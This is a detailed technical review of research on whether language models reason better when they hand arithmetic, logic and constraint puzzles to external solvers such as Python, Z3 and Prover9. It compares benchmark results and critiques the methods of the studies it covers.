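Very small models have more to gain from solvers. Sadhu and colleagues ran Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, on a Raspberry Pi and tested it on 100 questions, 25 each of arithmetic, algebra, logic and word problems. On its own, with at most 30 tokens per answer, the model got 37.3% right. Their router, which sends arithmetic, algebra and logic questions to solvers and word problems to the model, got 98.3%. They compared the router with program-of-thought prompting and with a tool-calling agent, in which the same model chose among the same solvers.

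| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Router, up to 512 tokens per word problem | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 98.3% |
| Router, up to 30 tokens per word problem | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 78.0% |
| Program of thought | 96% | 88% | 16% | 88% | 72.0% |
| Tool-calling agent | 95% | 76% | 59% | 5% | 58.7% |

In the agent, a small model has to operate the solvers itself. On the first three kinds of question, it often failed to call the logic engine, and it wrote malformed calls to the algebra solver. The router avoids both problems because these questions never reach the model. It is also faster, taking 1 millisecond for an arithmetic question that took the model 6.3 seconds.

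The overall scores exaggerate the router's advantage. The agent had to answer every question with a single tool call, so it could not reason through a word problem, while the router's model could write up to 512 tokens. When the router was limited to 30 tokens, its score on word problems fell from 93% to 12%. Its solvers were the same, so the drop comes entirely from losing the chain of thought. Program of thought, the only other system to do well on word problems, got 88%, about one question fewer than the router. It fell behind mainly on logic, where the model could not turn rules in English into correct Python.

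The test set is weak evidence of how the router would handle ordinary users' questions. Each kind of question comes from a different dataset with its own style, and the arithmetic questions follow templates, so the kinds are easy to tell apart. A set of hand-written rules also sorted all 100 correctly. The logic engine parses sentences in the style of RuleTaker, the dataset that supplied the logic questions. Sadhu and colleagues added the solvers one at a time and measured each version on the same 100 questions, so the final score does not come from a fully independent test.

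The sample is small too. Each question was run three times, but the solvers return the same answer every time, so 300 trials give little more information than 100 questions. Even a score of 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 87%. The sample is enough to show that the router beats the agent on questions already close to formal, where the differences are large, but not to rank the router against program of thought on word problems.

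A hand-coded version of the router, with the same solvers, got 99% and failed on only one question, a word problem from GSM8K. Allan has 40 cannolis and twice as much corn. He buys 60 more cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", and the question asks for the total. The official answer, 200, assumes this means 40 fewer than the 60 he bought. Phi-4-mini took it to mean 40 fewer than the 100 he now has, and got 240. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that the intended number is the 40 he started with, but that would give 180. Python would compute the total correctly under any of these readings.

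## Does the gain come from writing a program or from running it?

To find out which part of program-aided prompting produces its gain, researchers add a condition in which the model writes the program and then works out the output itself. In these experiments, nearly all of the gain comes from running the program. The gain is smaller for models that can trace a program accurately on their own.

The PAL experiments of 2022 included an early version of this test. When Codex had to state the output of its own programs instead of having them run, its GSM8K score fell from 72.0% to 23.2%. But Codex had to give the answer straight after the program, with no room to work through it line by line.

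### Where a chain of thought helps

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, beginning with which tasks benefit from a chain of thought. Among 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, they found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer from the same model on the same dataset, with 1,218 comparisons in total. On average, a chain of thought raised accuracy by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path in a graph), 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logic. On all other tasks combined, including commonsense questions, translation and reading comprehension, it raised accuracy only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

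Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. With a chain of thought, average accuracy rose from 22.6% to 50.2% on the mathematical datasets and from 74.8% to 75.7% on the commonsense datasets.

They also found that an equals sign is a simple marker of where the chain helps. A chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score by 17.7 points on MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from business to physics. Of those points, 17.1 came from the 44% of questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. For the other 13 models, such questions accounted for between 51% and 98% of the gain. The sign mostly marks cases in which the model ended up calculating, and since it may appear only in the response, a user can't always tell from it in advance whether a chain is worth using.

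Newer tests gave similar results. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that chain of thought raised three models' scores by an average of about 60 points on both GSM8K and MATH, but by only 3.2 on MMLU (the older version of the exam set) and 1.4 on a set of school science questions. Its effect on writing programs was more erratic. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, it lowered one model's score by 28.7 points and raised another's by 23.2.

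Solvers can also do most of the tasks where a chain of thought helps. Sprague and colleagues therefore suspected that the chain mainly performs the same kind of computation as a solver, but less reliably.

### Five ways to divide the work

To test this, Sprague and colleagues gave models the same questions in five settings. Two were direct answering and chain of thought. In the other three, the model first wrote a formal plan, then either answered immediately, worked through the plan step by step, or passed it to a solver. For the concert problem, the plan would be a short Python program that divides 48 by 1.2. For logic questions, the plan was a set of logical formulas and the solver was Z3.

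The table shows results for GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model. ContextHub and FOLIO are sets of logic questions in English. The ContextHub column covers only that set's simplest deductive questions.

| Setting | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | ContextHub | FOLIO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 32.8% | 12.3% | 44.3% | 64.0% |
| Chain of thought | 94.2% | 52.2% | 59.2% | 70.4% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 39.3% | 17.4% | 56.2% | 63.5% |
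| Plan, then chain of thought | 92.0% | 51.5% | 63.2% | 70.4% |
| Plan, then solver | 90.5% | 70.4% | 90.7% | 62.6% |

Writing a program helped little on the word problems. A model that wrote a correct program still usually got the answer wrong if it had to state the result immediately. If it could work through the program in steps, it did about as well as with an ordinary chain of thought, though slightly worse on GSM8K.

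The solver's effect depended on the dataset. On GSM8K, three of the four models in the detailed results scored 1.7 to 6.1 points higher with chain of thought than with Python, and only Mistral 7B, the weakest, did better with Python. On GSM-Hard, all four did better with Python, by 18 to 26 points, although some of that lead probably comes from GSM-Hard's absurd stories and program-generated answer key. Sprague and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver. That fits GSM-Hard and ContextHub well but not GSM8K, where the numbers are small enough for the model to handle.

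On FOLIO, the solver lowered GPT-4o Mini's score by 7.8 points. Z3 could not process 25.1% of the model's translations, so Sprague and colleagues substituted a random guess among three options for each of those. If a third of the guesses were right, the model and Z3 got about 72% of the remaining questions right, close to the 70.4% that chain of thought scored on the full set. The loss seems to come mostly from translations that Z3 could not process. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the questions the model managed to translate may have been easier.

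A weakness of the design is that Python was not necessarily running the same programs that the model had worked through. The worked examples in the prompt came from Ye and colleagues when the model executed the plans itself, and from Gao and colleagues when Python executed them. The study also covers only prompted models, the newest being GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Long-reasoning models were not yet common, so its results can't show how much a solver adds to a model that checks its own calculations for thousands of tokens.

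### The same program, executed two ways

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, fixed the first problem by using one program for both kinds of execution. They compared three conditions:

| Condition | What the model writes | What produces the answer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
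| Prose | Reasoning in words, with code forbidden | The model | 17.21% |
| Simulation | A Python program, then a walk through it in words | The model | 17.37% |
| Execution | The same program as in simulation | Python | 48.84% |

The 40 tasks were algorithmic, such as adding long numbers, sorting lists, matching strings and finding short routes through a network. Six models each attempted 1,113 problems three times, giving 20,034 comparisons. The models were Codestral (a Mistral model for coding), Mixtral 8x22B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

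Simulation scored 0.15 points higher than prose, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.61, so any benefit from writing code alone is tiny at best. Execution scored 31.47 points higher than simulation, with an interval from 29.20 to 33.71. Its lead ranged from about 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 37 for Codestral. Simulation and prose were never more than 1.2 points apart, and which one scored higher varied by model.

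However, an average over 40 tasks hides a lot of variation between them. Tong and colleagues also group the tasks by how fast a standard algorithm's running time grows with input size. A quadratic-time task takes about four times as long when the input doubles. For NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Problems | Prose | Simulation | Execution |
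| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NP-hard | 6 | 360 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| Quadratic time | 16 | 297 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| Constant time | 3 | 180 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| Linear time | 4 | 135 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Logarithmic time | 1 | 35 | 22.4% | 28.6% | 32.9% |
| All others | 10 | 106 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The six NP-hard tasks account for more than half of the overall gain. On these tasks, Python may do more than carry out the model's own steps. The interpreter had several scientific libraries, including PuLP, which passes optimisation problems to a dedicated solver. A program that calls PuLP only states the problem, so a model simulating the program would have to do the search itself. Some of the gain probably comes from the solver's search, and that part is better compared with the gain from a constraint solver than from a calculator.

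Every condition scored zero on ten tasks. These include sorting, which takes one line of Python, so the cause is more likely to be how the benchmark words its questions or checks the answers than how hard the tasks are. Without them, execution would score about 54% and prose about 19%, so the main result still holds.

### What simulation costs

Tong and colleagues derive a formula for the gap between execution and simulation. Let C be the event that running the program gives the right answer, e the model's error rate when it simulates a program for which C holds, and r its success rate when C does not hold. The model can succeed when C does not hold if, for example, it notices a mistake in the program or solves the problem without using it.

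With execution, the answer is wrong exactly when C fails:

error(execution) = Pr(not C)

With simulation, the answer can be wrong in two ways. The program works but the model slips, or the program fails and the model doesn't rescue it:

error(simulation) = Pr(C) · e + Pr(not C) · (1 − r)

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels one Pr(not C) and leaves

extra error of simulation = Pr(C) · e − Pr(not C) · r

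The first term is the damage done by slips, and the second is the credit for rescues. In the experiment the first term was 33.08 points and the second 1.61, and 33.08 − 1.61 = 31.47, the measured gap. The match is no evidence for a theory, since the formula is bookkeeping and would balance for any data. The sizes of the two terms are what the experiment adds. Together with the 48.84% accuracy of execution, they fix how often each combination occurred:

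| | Simulation right | Simulation wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program right | 15.76% | 33.08% |
| Program wrong | 1.61% | 49.55% |

Dividing each term by its probability gives e = 33.08 / 48.84, or about 68%, and r = 1.61 / 51.16, or about 3%. When the models wrote a working program, they got its output wrong about two times out of three, and they almost never reached the right answer after writing a program that failed. The 3% is an upper bound on how often they repaired a failed program, because it includes cases where the model may have answered straight from the question.

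Running the program would help much less if the model simulated it more accurately. With a simulation error rate of 5% instead of 68%, and everything else unchanged, the formula gives a gap of 2.44 − 1.61 = 0.83 points. A large gap therefore depends on the model being bad at simulation, which varies by model and program.

In nearly half of all cases, both the program and the simulation failed, and better execution can't fix those. Tong and colleagues found that 70% of the failed programs ran normally but returned a wrong answer. The rest had syntax errors, crashed or ran out of time. The model still has to come up with the plan, which complicates any claim that the reasoning happens in the solver.

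### When the model should execute some of the program

Rescues are more common on other kinds of task, such as predicting the output a programming problem expects for a given test input, which *DuET* (2026) studies. A model can write a program and have Python run it, or write looser pseudocode and work through that itself. Working through the pseudocode often gave better predictions for up to about 100 executed lines, but beyond that the model's mistakes accumulated and it did worse. A generated program may contain a bug, which Python will execute as written, while a model that can still see the problem statement can sometimes work around it. *DuET* therefore combines the two methods.

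Some steps can't be written as ordinary code. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of counting the fruits in a list of an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums. Python can easily add up the numbers, but no short function can decide what counts as a fruit. The paper's method lets the model write a line such as `is_fruit(object)` without defining the function. Python runs the lines it can, and when a line fails, the model supplies the result before Python continues. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks, this method scored 84%, 12 points more than chain of thought. Li and colleagues found that they needed both Python and the model to reach this score. On GSM8K, however, Python alone could solve most problems.

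Each of Tong and colleagues' tasks has one checkable answer, and Python can carry out every step, so the tasks favour execution about as much as any benchmark could.

### Did the model really trace its program?

In the simulation condition, the model writes the program, a step-by-step trace of it and the answer in a single pass, so the answer need not follow from the program. The model may have written the code only because the prompt demanded it, then reasoned as it would have in the prose condition. The experiment therefore can't distinguish between two explanations for the 0.15-point difference: writing code may be no better than writing prose, or the models may hardly have used the code. The case for execution doesn't depend on which is right, because there Python ran the program.

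Tong and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that code should be no worse than prose. They split a written solution into a core, B, which determines the answer, and surface detail, U, such as variable names or turns of phrase. In a problem solved by filling in a table, B would include the rule for computing each entry. They assume that the answer is a linear function of B plus noise, and that prose has all the surface variation of code plus some extra, η:

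U(prose) = U(code) + η

The extra variation η averages to zero whatever the core and the code's surface detail are. A linear predictor multiplies B by weights a and U by weights v and adds the results. Its expected squared error is a term that depends only on a, plus vᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the surface detail U. Since η can only increase the variation in U, vᵀΣv is at least as large for prose as for code. Every linear predictor therefore does at least as well with code as with prose.

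The proof is sound, but its assumptions contain most of the conclusion. It assumes that prose carries no useful information that code lacks, which is false for the fruit example. A language model is also not a linear predictor, and Tong and colleagues present the theory mainly as a source of intuition.

In one experiment, models translated their programs into prose, and models were then given the question with either this translation or an original prose solution. Both versions beat the question alone, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. But in a closer look at Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy was 32.7% with the question alone, 55.7% with the original prose, and between 42.4% and 50.0% with the translations, depending on how many examples the translation prompt contained. Either translation loses information or prose contains something that the code did not, so the experiment only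 weakly supports treating code and prose as equivalent.

The gain seems to depend little on which formal language the model writes in. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) compares training a model to answer arithmetic problems in prose, in Python or in Lean, a proof language that can also express programs. As the number of operations rose from two to six, accuracy with prose fell from 69% to 11%, while accuracy with Python and with Lean stayed at 86% or higher. Python and Lean differed by only 0.4 points overall. The study didn't test having the model simulate a program instead of running it, so these figures can't separate the effect of writing a program from the effect of running it.

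### Does the result hold for stronger models?

Most of the six models in the main experiment were small or already old when the paper appeared, so Tong and colleagues ran 350 of the problems on two stronger ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They report that the findings generally held. Execution scores higher in both rows of their results, but they calculated each percentage from a different number of responses, presumably because their software could not parse the rest. The table adds a second calculation that counts every missing response as wrong.

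| Model and method of counting | Prose | Simulation | Execution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, as reported | 42.6% (149 of 350) | 41.4% (145 of 350) | 54.0% (175 of 324) |
| GPT-5.4, out of all 350 | 42.6% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, as reported | 52.7% (174 of 330) | 73.4% (116 of 158) | 77.5% (107 of 138) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, out of all 350 | 49.7% | 33.1% | 30.6% |

For GPT-5.4, execution beats simulation by about 13 or 9 points, depending on whether missing responses count as wrong. Both gains are much smaller than the 31-point average in the main experiment. For Claude Opus 4.6, the order reverses. More than half of its responses are missing from the two conditions that use code, so its 77.5% score may cover only the problems it found easy to answer in the required format. Counting every missing response as wrong is too harsh if the format caused the failures, so the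 Opus figures are inconclusive. Missing responses also affect the result for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model tested separately. Its reported 8-point gain from execution becomes a 2-point loss when they count as wrong.

The smaller gain for GPT-5.4 fits the formula if stronger models make fewer slips. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) measured something close to e directly. They gave four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, 427 correct Python programs with 12 inputs each, and asked what each program would do. The models were right 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the type of input, an error rate of 2% to 15% instead of 68%. The programs were short, averaging 8 lines in one source and 12 in the other, and the models did not have to write them.

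Even so, computation errors caused nearly half of the wrong answers on valid inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, evaluated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9. Abdollahi and colleagues corrected 58% of the computation errors by having a tool supply reliable intermediate results.

Reasoning models of that period still failed at longer procedures. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that when such models were given the complete algorithm for two puzzles and only had to carry it out, their accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as when they had to find the method themselves. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. Solving it with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. A Python program of a few lines can list these moves immediately, while a model has to write them all out without a mistake.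 The collapse may therefore partly reflect the amount of text the models had to produce.

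## Do solvers help with logic and constraint puzzles?

Solvers help most with puzzles that are quick to state but take a long search to solve. On ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, GPT-4o solved 28.2% with a chain of thought and 71.7% by writing a specification for a constraint solver. Solvers do badly when an argument depends on facts missing from the question, because they use only what the model gives them. Reasoning models have since caught up on much of ZebraLogic by writing far longer chains of thought, but the best hybrid systems still score higher.

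### Why search is hard to do in text

ZebraLogic consists of zebra puzzles, which describe a row of houses. Each house has one value for each of several features, such as its occupant's name, drink and hobby, and no two houses share a value. In a three-house example from *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), Arnold drinks water and does not live in the first house. Eric drinks milk, and the milk drinker does not live in the second house. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker, and the photographer does not live in the first house.

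Someone lives to the left of Eric, so he is not in the first house and must be in the third. The cook is therefore in the second house. Arnold cannot be in the first house, so he is the cook, which leaves the first house for Peter. Eric must be the photographer.

With H houses and F features, each feature's values can go in H! different orders, which gives (H!)^F arrangements in total. The example above has 6³ = 216. A puzzle with five houses and five features has 120⁵, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. (He and Wang print the formula as H! × F, which would give only 600.)

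In larger puzzles, the clues often don't directly determine the next step. If the tea drinker and the coffee drinker are neighbours in a row of five houses, eight placements are possible. When no other clue decides between them, the solver has to pick one, work out its consequences, and backtrack if they lead to a contradiction. Lin and colleagues measure how much backtracking a puzzle needs by counting the contradictions, or conflicts, that Z3 runs into.

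A solver can backtrack with very little computation. A model has to write out each guess and its consequences, and abandoned guesses stay in its context alongside the facts it has established. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, OpenAI's o1-preview used about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict. Above 30 conflicts, the token count stopped rising even though the puzzles kept getting harder. The puzzles are NP-hard, so the amount of text a model needs may grow exponentially with puzzle size. Solvers face the same growth but can handle much larger puzzles before reaching their limits.

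Writing many short answers is a poor substitute for backtracking. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each puzzle 128 times, and at least one answer was correct for 69.1% of puzzles, compared with 31.7% for a single answer. But choosing the most common answer solved only 37.6%. A program could find the correct grid by checking each one against the clues, but it would need the clues in formal notation, and with those it could solve the puzzle directly.

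### The first logic translators

Three systems from 2023 set the pattern of translating a logic problem and leaving the deduction to a solver. SatLM, by Ye and colleagues, writes specifications for Z3. LINC, by Olausson and colleagues, writes first-order logic, a notation with symbols for "every" and "some", and passes it to Prover9. Logic-LM, by Pan and colleagues, uses four solvers for four kinds of problem. With GPT-4, its results were:

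| Dataset | Task | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Translations that ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PrOntoQA | Chains of rules about imaginary creatures | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% |
| ProofWriter | Chains of rules in simple English | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% |
| FOLIO | Arguments written by experts in natural English | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% |
| LogicalDeduction | Putting objects in order | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% |
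| AR-LSAT | Puzzles from the US law school admission test | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% |

Pan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.4% over chain of thought for GPT-3.5, or about 9 percentage points. For GPT-4, the average gain was about 5 percentage points.

Even these gains did not all come from the solver. When a translation failed to run, Logic-LM fell back on a chain of thought, so about two-thirds of its AR-LSAT answers involved no solver. On PrOntoQA, every translation ran but one answer in six was wrong, while GPT-4 reasoning in words got nearly all the questions right. When the model revised its translations after error messages, the share that ran on AR-LSAT rose from 32.6% to 39.8%, but their accuracy fell slightly, from 60.0% to 58.8%.

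### Each solver has its own language

The early systems used different solvers, so their scores reflect both the quality of the method and the difficulty of the solver's language. In *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024) separated the two by giving four models the same questions and changing only the solver. They allowed no retries or guessing, so a translation that failed to run counted as wrong.

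The best solver depended on the model. Averaged over all the datasets, GPT-4o scored 91.7% with Prover9 and 73.5% with Z3, while Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 63.8% with Prover9 and 86.1% with Z3. The difference was largest on FOLIO, where 84% of GPT-4o's translations ran in Prover9 and only 40% in Z3. Pyke could not handle FOLIO because it cannot express "either A or B, but not both".

Lam and colleagues conclude that accuracy rises with the share of translations that run, and report correlations of 0.98 for Prover9, 0.94 for Pyke and 0.82 for Z3. Some correlation is inevitable, because a translation that does not run is never counted as correct. The figures for Prover9 and Z3 look swapped. In the paper's main test, which gave one worked example in the prompt, accuracy with Z3 was never more than 6.5 percentage points below the share of translations that ran. With Prover9, 86.8% of Gemini's translations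 ran on one version of ProofWriter, but only 62.5% of its answers were correct. A recalculation from those results gives a correlation above 0.99 for Z3 and about 0.91 for Prover9, so in that test a running translation was a better sign of a correct answer with Z3 than with Prover9.

Small syntax errors can decide these scores. When Lam and colleagues reran SatLM on ProofWriter, only 20% of its programs ran, down from 99%, because the then-current version of GPT-3.5 kept leaving out a closing bracket. Someone who saw only the final score might think the model had become worse at logic.

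### Where a solver beats a chain of thought

He and Wang (December 2025) compared the two approaches on problems with very different demands. Their main model, GPT-4o, wrote either Prolog or Python with a solver library. In most tests, the prompt included their worked example of declarative code.

| Benchmark | Chain of thought | With a solver | Code behind the solver score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
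| ZebraLogic | 28.2% | 71.7% | Python, with example |
| GSM-Hard | 69.1% | 78.0% | Prolog, with example |
| GSM-Reversed (find a missing number, given the answer) | 90.3% | 87.8% | Prolog, with example |
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 87.7% | Python, no example |
| EntailmentBank (build an argument from known facts) | 81.8% | 27.4% | Prolog, no example |

The solver did better than chain-of-thought on problems that needed a long search or arithmetic with large numbers, and worse on those that needed only a few steps of ordinary reading. The chain-of-thought score for ZebraLogic appears to come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so the two methods did not share a prompt, but a difference of 43.5 points is too large for the prompts to explain. On the harder puzzles, even CodeLlama-13B, a small coding model, got 20.0% with Python, while GPT-4o got 8.9% reasoning in words.

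The solver's speed can also limit the score. GPT-4o's Prolog programs solved 70% of puzzles with four houses and five features but none with four houses and six. They solved some puzzles at every size with up to 8 million possible arrangements and none at any size with 190 million or more. This sudden drop suggests that the programs tried arrangements one by one until time ran out. Scores with Python fell more gradually, to 12.5% on the largest puzzles, which had six houses and six features.

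### More attempts or a better example

He and Wang also tested how much of the solver's success came from letting the model fix its syntax errors. They limited GPT-4o to one, two or ten attempts on GSM-Hard and on 160 medium-sized zebra puzzles.

| What GPT-4o wrote | GSM-Hard, 1 attempt | GSM-Hard, 10 attempts | Zebra puzzles, 1 attempt | Zebra puzzles, 10 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
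| Prolog, no example | 49% | 71% | 43% | 43% |
| Prolog, with example | 73% | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Python, no example | 75% | 76% | 49% | 51% |
| Python, with example | 71% | 73% | 84% | 84% |

Retries helped a lot only with Prolog on GSM-Hard without a worked example, where the model made many syntax errors. On the zebra puzzles, retries made almost no difference, while a worked example added 33 to 40 points. The model's programs for these puzzles ran, but they solved the wrong problem or attempted to deduce the answer step by step. A worked example does not always help, since it slightly lowered the score on GSM-Hard with Python.

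### Premises that nobody states

EntailmentBank shows the opposite weakness. Lam and colleagues note that a reader can tell from "People like Mark love barbecue" that Mark is human, but a solver cannot, because that fact is not among the premises. He and Wang also cite sentences with nested clauses, such as one about how the amount of carbon dioxide in the air falls when plants absorb it, and statements about what is possible or necessary, which need special treatment in ordinary logic.

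A solver could probably score higher than the 27.4% on EntailmentBank, because He and Wang tested only Prolog without an example there, their weakest setting. On ZebraLogic, adding an example doubled Prolog's score from 28.9% to 58.8%. But the same doubling on EntailmentBank would give only about 55%, far behind the chain of thought.

Sometimes the unstated part of a puzzle is a matter of interpretation. GPT-3.5 translated "Marvin cannot be from Earth and from Mars" as "not both", which is what the sentence literally says. Lam and colleagues count this as an error because the sentence is meant to say that Marvin is from exactly one of the two. A solver could not have chosen between these readings, since both translate into well-formed logic.

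### Reasoning models without a solver

Models that write long chains of thought do far better on zebra puzzles than GPT-4o. In early 2025, Lin and colleagues found that o1 solved 81.0% of the puzzles and DeepSeek-R1 78.7%. Both were nearly perfect on the smallest puzzles. On those with at least 10¹⁰ possible arrangements, o1 solved 42.5%, DeepSeek-R1 28.5%, and GPT-4o 0.5%.

At about the same time, *Logic.py* (Kesseli, O'Hearn and Cabral, 2025) reported similar or better results from a much weaker model with a solver. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B solved 24.9% of ZebraLogic on its own and 91.4% with this system, a tool gain of 66.5 points. The model first describes the houses and their features in a language based on Python, then writes each clue as a condition that the finished grid must meet. Software converts this into a C program, and CBMC, a tool for finding bugs in such programs, searches for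 a grid that meets every condition. The prompts contain no solved zebra puzzle. If the code has a syntax error or the conditions contradict each other, the process starts over.

As of June 2026, the best model without a solver on the ZebraLogic leaderboard was o3-mini, from January 2025, which scored 91.7%. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) compares this with 97.9% for its hybrid system, which uses Devstral Small 2, a Mistral coding model with 24 billion parameters. The solver's lead over the best chain of thought on this benchmark has therefore shrunk to about six points, and newer models that aren't on the leaderboard may have closed it. The two systems also use different models, so the gap doesn't measure how much the solver helps.

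The solver handles exact-cover problems, which ask for a selection of groups that together contain every item exactly once. In a zebra puzzle, the items include every clue and every cell of the grid, so a valid selection fills each cell once and uses each clue. A proper puzzle has exactly one solution, so if the solver finds none, the software reports to the model that some clue is too strict, and if it finds several, that some clue is too loose. This feedback raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score from 92.7% to 95.0% but did not help Devstral.

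A solver should matter most on the larger puzzles. Skaisgiris and colleagues built ZebraExtreme, a set of 400 such puzzles with up to eight houses and ten features, or 10⁴⁶ arrangements. None of the models they tested solved more than 1.25% without a solver, but OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b solved 84.75% with one.

The size of that difference depends partly on how much the models were allowed to write. The limit was about 30,000 tokens per puzzle on ZebraExtreme and about 4,000 on ZebraLogic, which is less than o1 used on average. Without a solver, gpt-oss-20b ran out of tokens on every ZebraExtreme puzzle before giving an answer. The limit hurt the hybrid systems too. With the solver, the reasoning model Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 39.4% on ZebraLogic and 60.25% on the harder ZebraExtreme, where it had more room to write. The near-zero scores show that these models can solve almost none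 of these puzzles within 30,000 tokens, but a stronger model with several hundred thousand tokens remains untested here.

Irrelevant clues can also still mislead models that write longer chains of thought. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) reports that five irrelevant clues lowered o3-mini's accuracy on puzzles with 4 × 5 grids by about 15 points, give or take 7. A true but irrelevant clue cannot change a solver's answer, although the model still has to translate it. Translation itself is hard for very small models. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) reports that a model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained to work with Z3, solved 87% of puzzles with two houses and two features. Such a puzzle has only four arrangements, so the search cannot have caused the errors.

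### Symbols inside the chain of thought

A model can also borrow the notation of a solver without using one. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, number the sentences of a problem and show the model worked examples in which every step names the rule and facts it uses. The model keeps a list of everything it has derived, which they call the knowledge base (KB). A step might look like this:

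```
F(KB(Charlie is green), Rule 8) => Charlie is blue
KB = {Charlie is green, Charlie is blue}
```

No program checks these lines. The notation makes the model write out which rule it is applying and helps it avoid looping or deriving the same fact twice. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the running list of facts, accuracy dropped.

On ProofWriter, the notation raised Qwen3-8B from 57.8% to 78.7% and Llama 3.1 8B from 44.8% to 68.7%. With GPT-4, it came within five points of Logic-LM on three of the four datasets and beat it by 17 points on PrOntoQA. Much of Logic-LM's gain over plain chain of thought on these datasets may therefore come from orderly record-keeping, which a model can do without a solver. However, the datasets need little search. LogicalDeduction problems have at most seven objects to put in order, so there are at most 5,040 possible orders, and Nguyen and colleagues did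 not include zebra puzzles.

On FOLIO, the symbolic notation lowered Qwen3-14B's score from 74.0% to 65.2%. Nguyen and colleagues explain that plain chain of thought uses outside knowledge, such as the fact that the tennis player Djokovic is famous, while the symbolic version uses only the stated facts. As with EntailmentBank, strict logic lowers scores on questions that expect readers to fill in unstated facts.

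### A solver as a teacher

*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) describes SPRING, a method that uses Z3 only during training, so the model solves puzzles on its own afterward. The model writes the clues in formal notation, then reasons in steps, each with a sentence and a formula. Z3 checks the formulas, and the results count toward the reinforcement learning reward.

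The main idea is to reward steps that add something new. A step counts as novel if it follows from the clues but not from the earlier steps alone, and does not repeat a clue. In the three-house puzzle, "the milk drinker is in the third house" would count. Saying it again would not, nor would "each house has one drink", which is true of every such puzzle. "Arnold is in the first house" would earn a penalty for contradicting the clues. For a set of formal clues that has exactly one solution, the reward is

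reward = 0.15 · parsed + 0.10 · format + 0.60 · accuracy + (0.5 + 0.5 · accuracy) · process

process = 0.40 · novel + 0.30 · consistent − 0.15 · contradictory

"Parsed" and "format" reward readable output, and "consistent" rewards steps that agree with the final answer. Accuracy is 1 for a fully correct grid and 0 otherwise, so good steps receive only half as much reward when the answer is wrong. If the formal clues contradict each other, the process term is dropped. Z3 checks each step against the model's own translation of the clues, so bad reasoning can be rewarded when a clue is mistranslated, though the accuracy term counteracts this.

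Ali and colleagues trained four models and compared SPRING with training that rewarded only readable output and correct answers. The table gives accuracy on 700 ZebraLogic puzzles. The first two columns show results from the better of two prompts.

| Model | Before training | Rewarded for answers | SPRING without the novelty reward | SPRING |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.9% | 38.6% | 19.3% | 54.0% |
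| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 24.0% | 67.3% | 61.4% | 73.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 18.7% | 49.0% | 53.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4% | 70.9% | 69.4% | 77.9% |

Z3's feedback added 6 to 15 points over rewarding answers alone. For every model except the smallest, most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning. Without the novelty reward, three of the four models did worse with Z3 than without it, perhaps because a model penalized for contradictions learns what to avoid but not how to make progress. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the full method also cut the average number of steps in a correct solution from 35 to 22.

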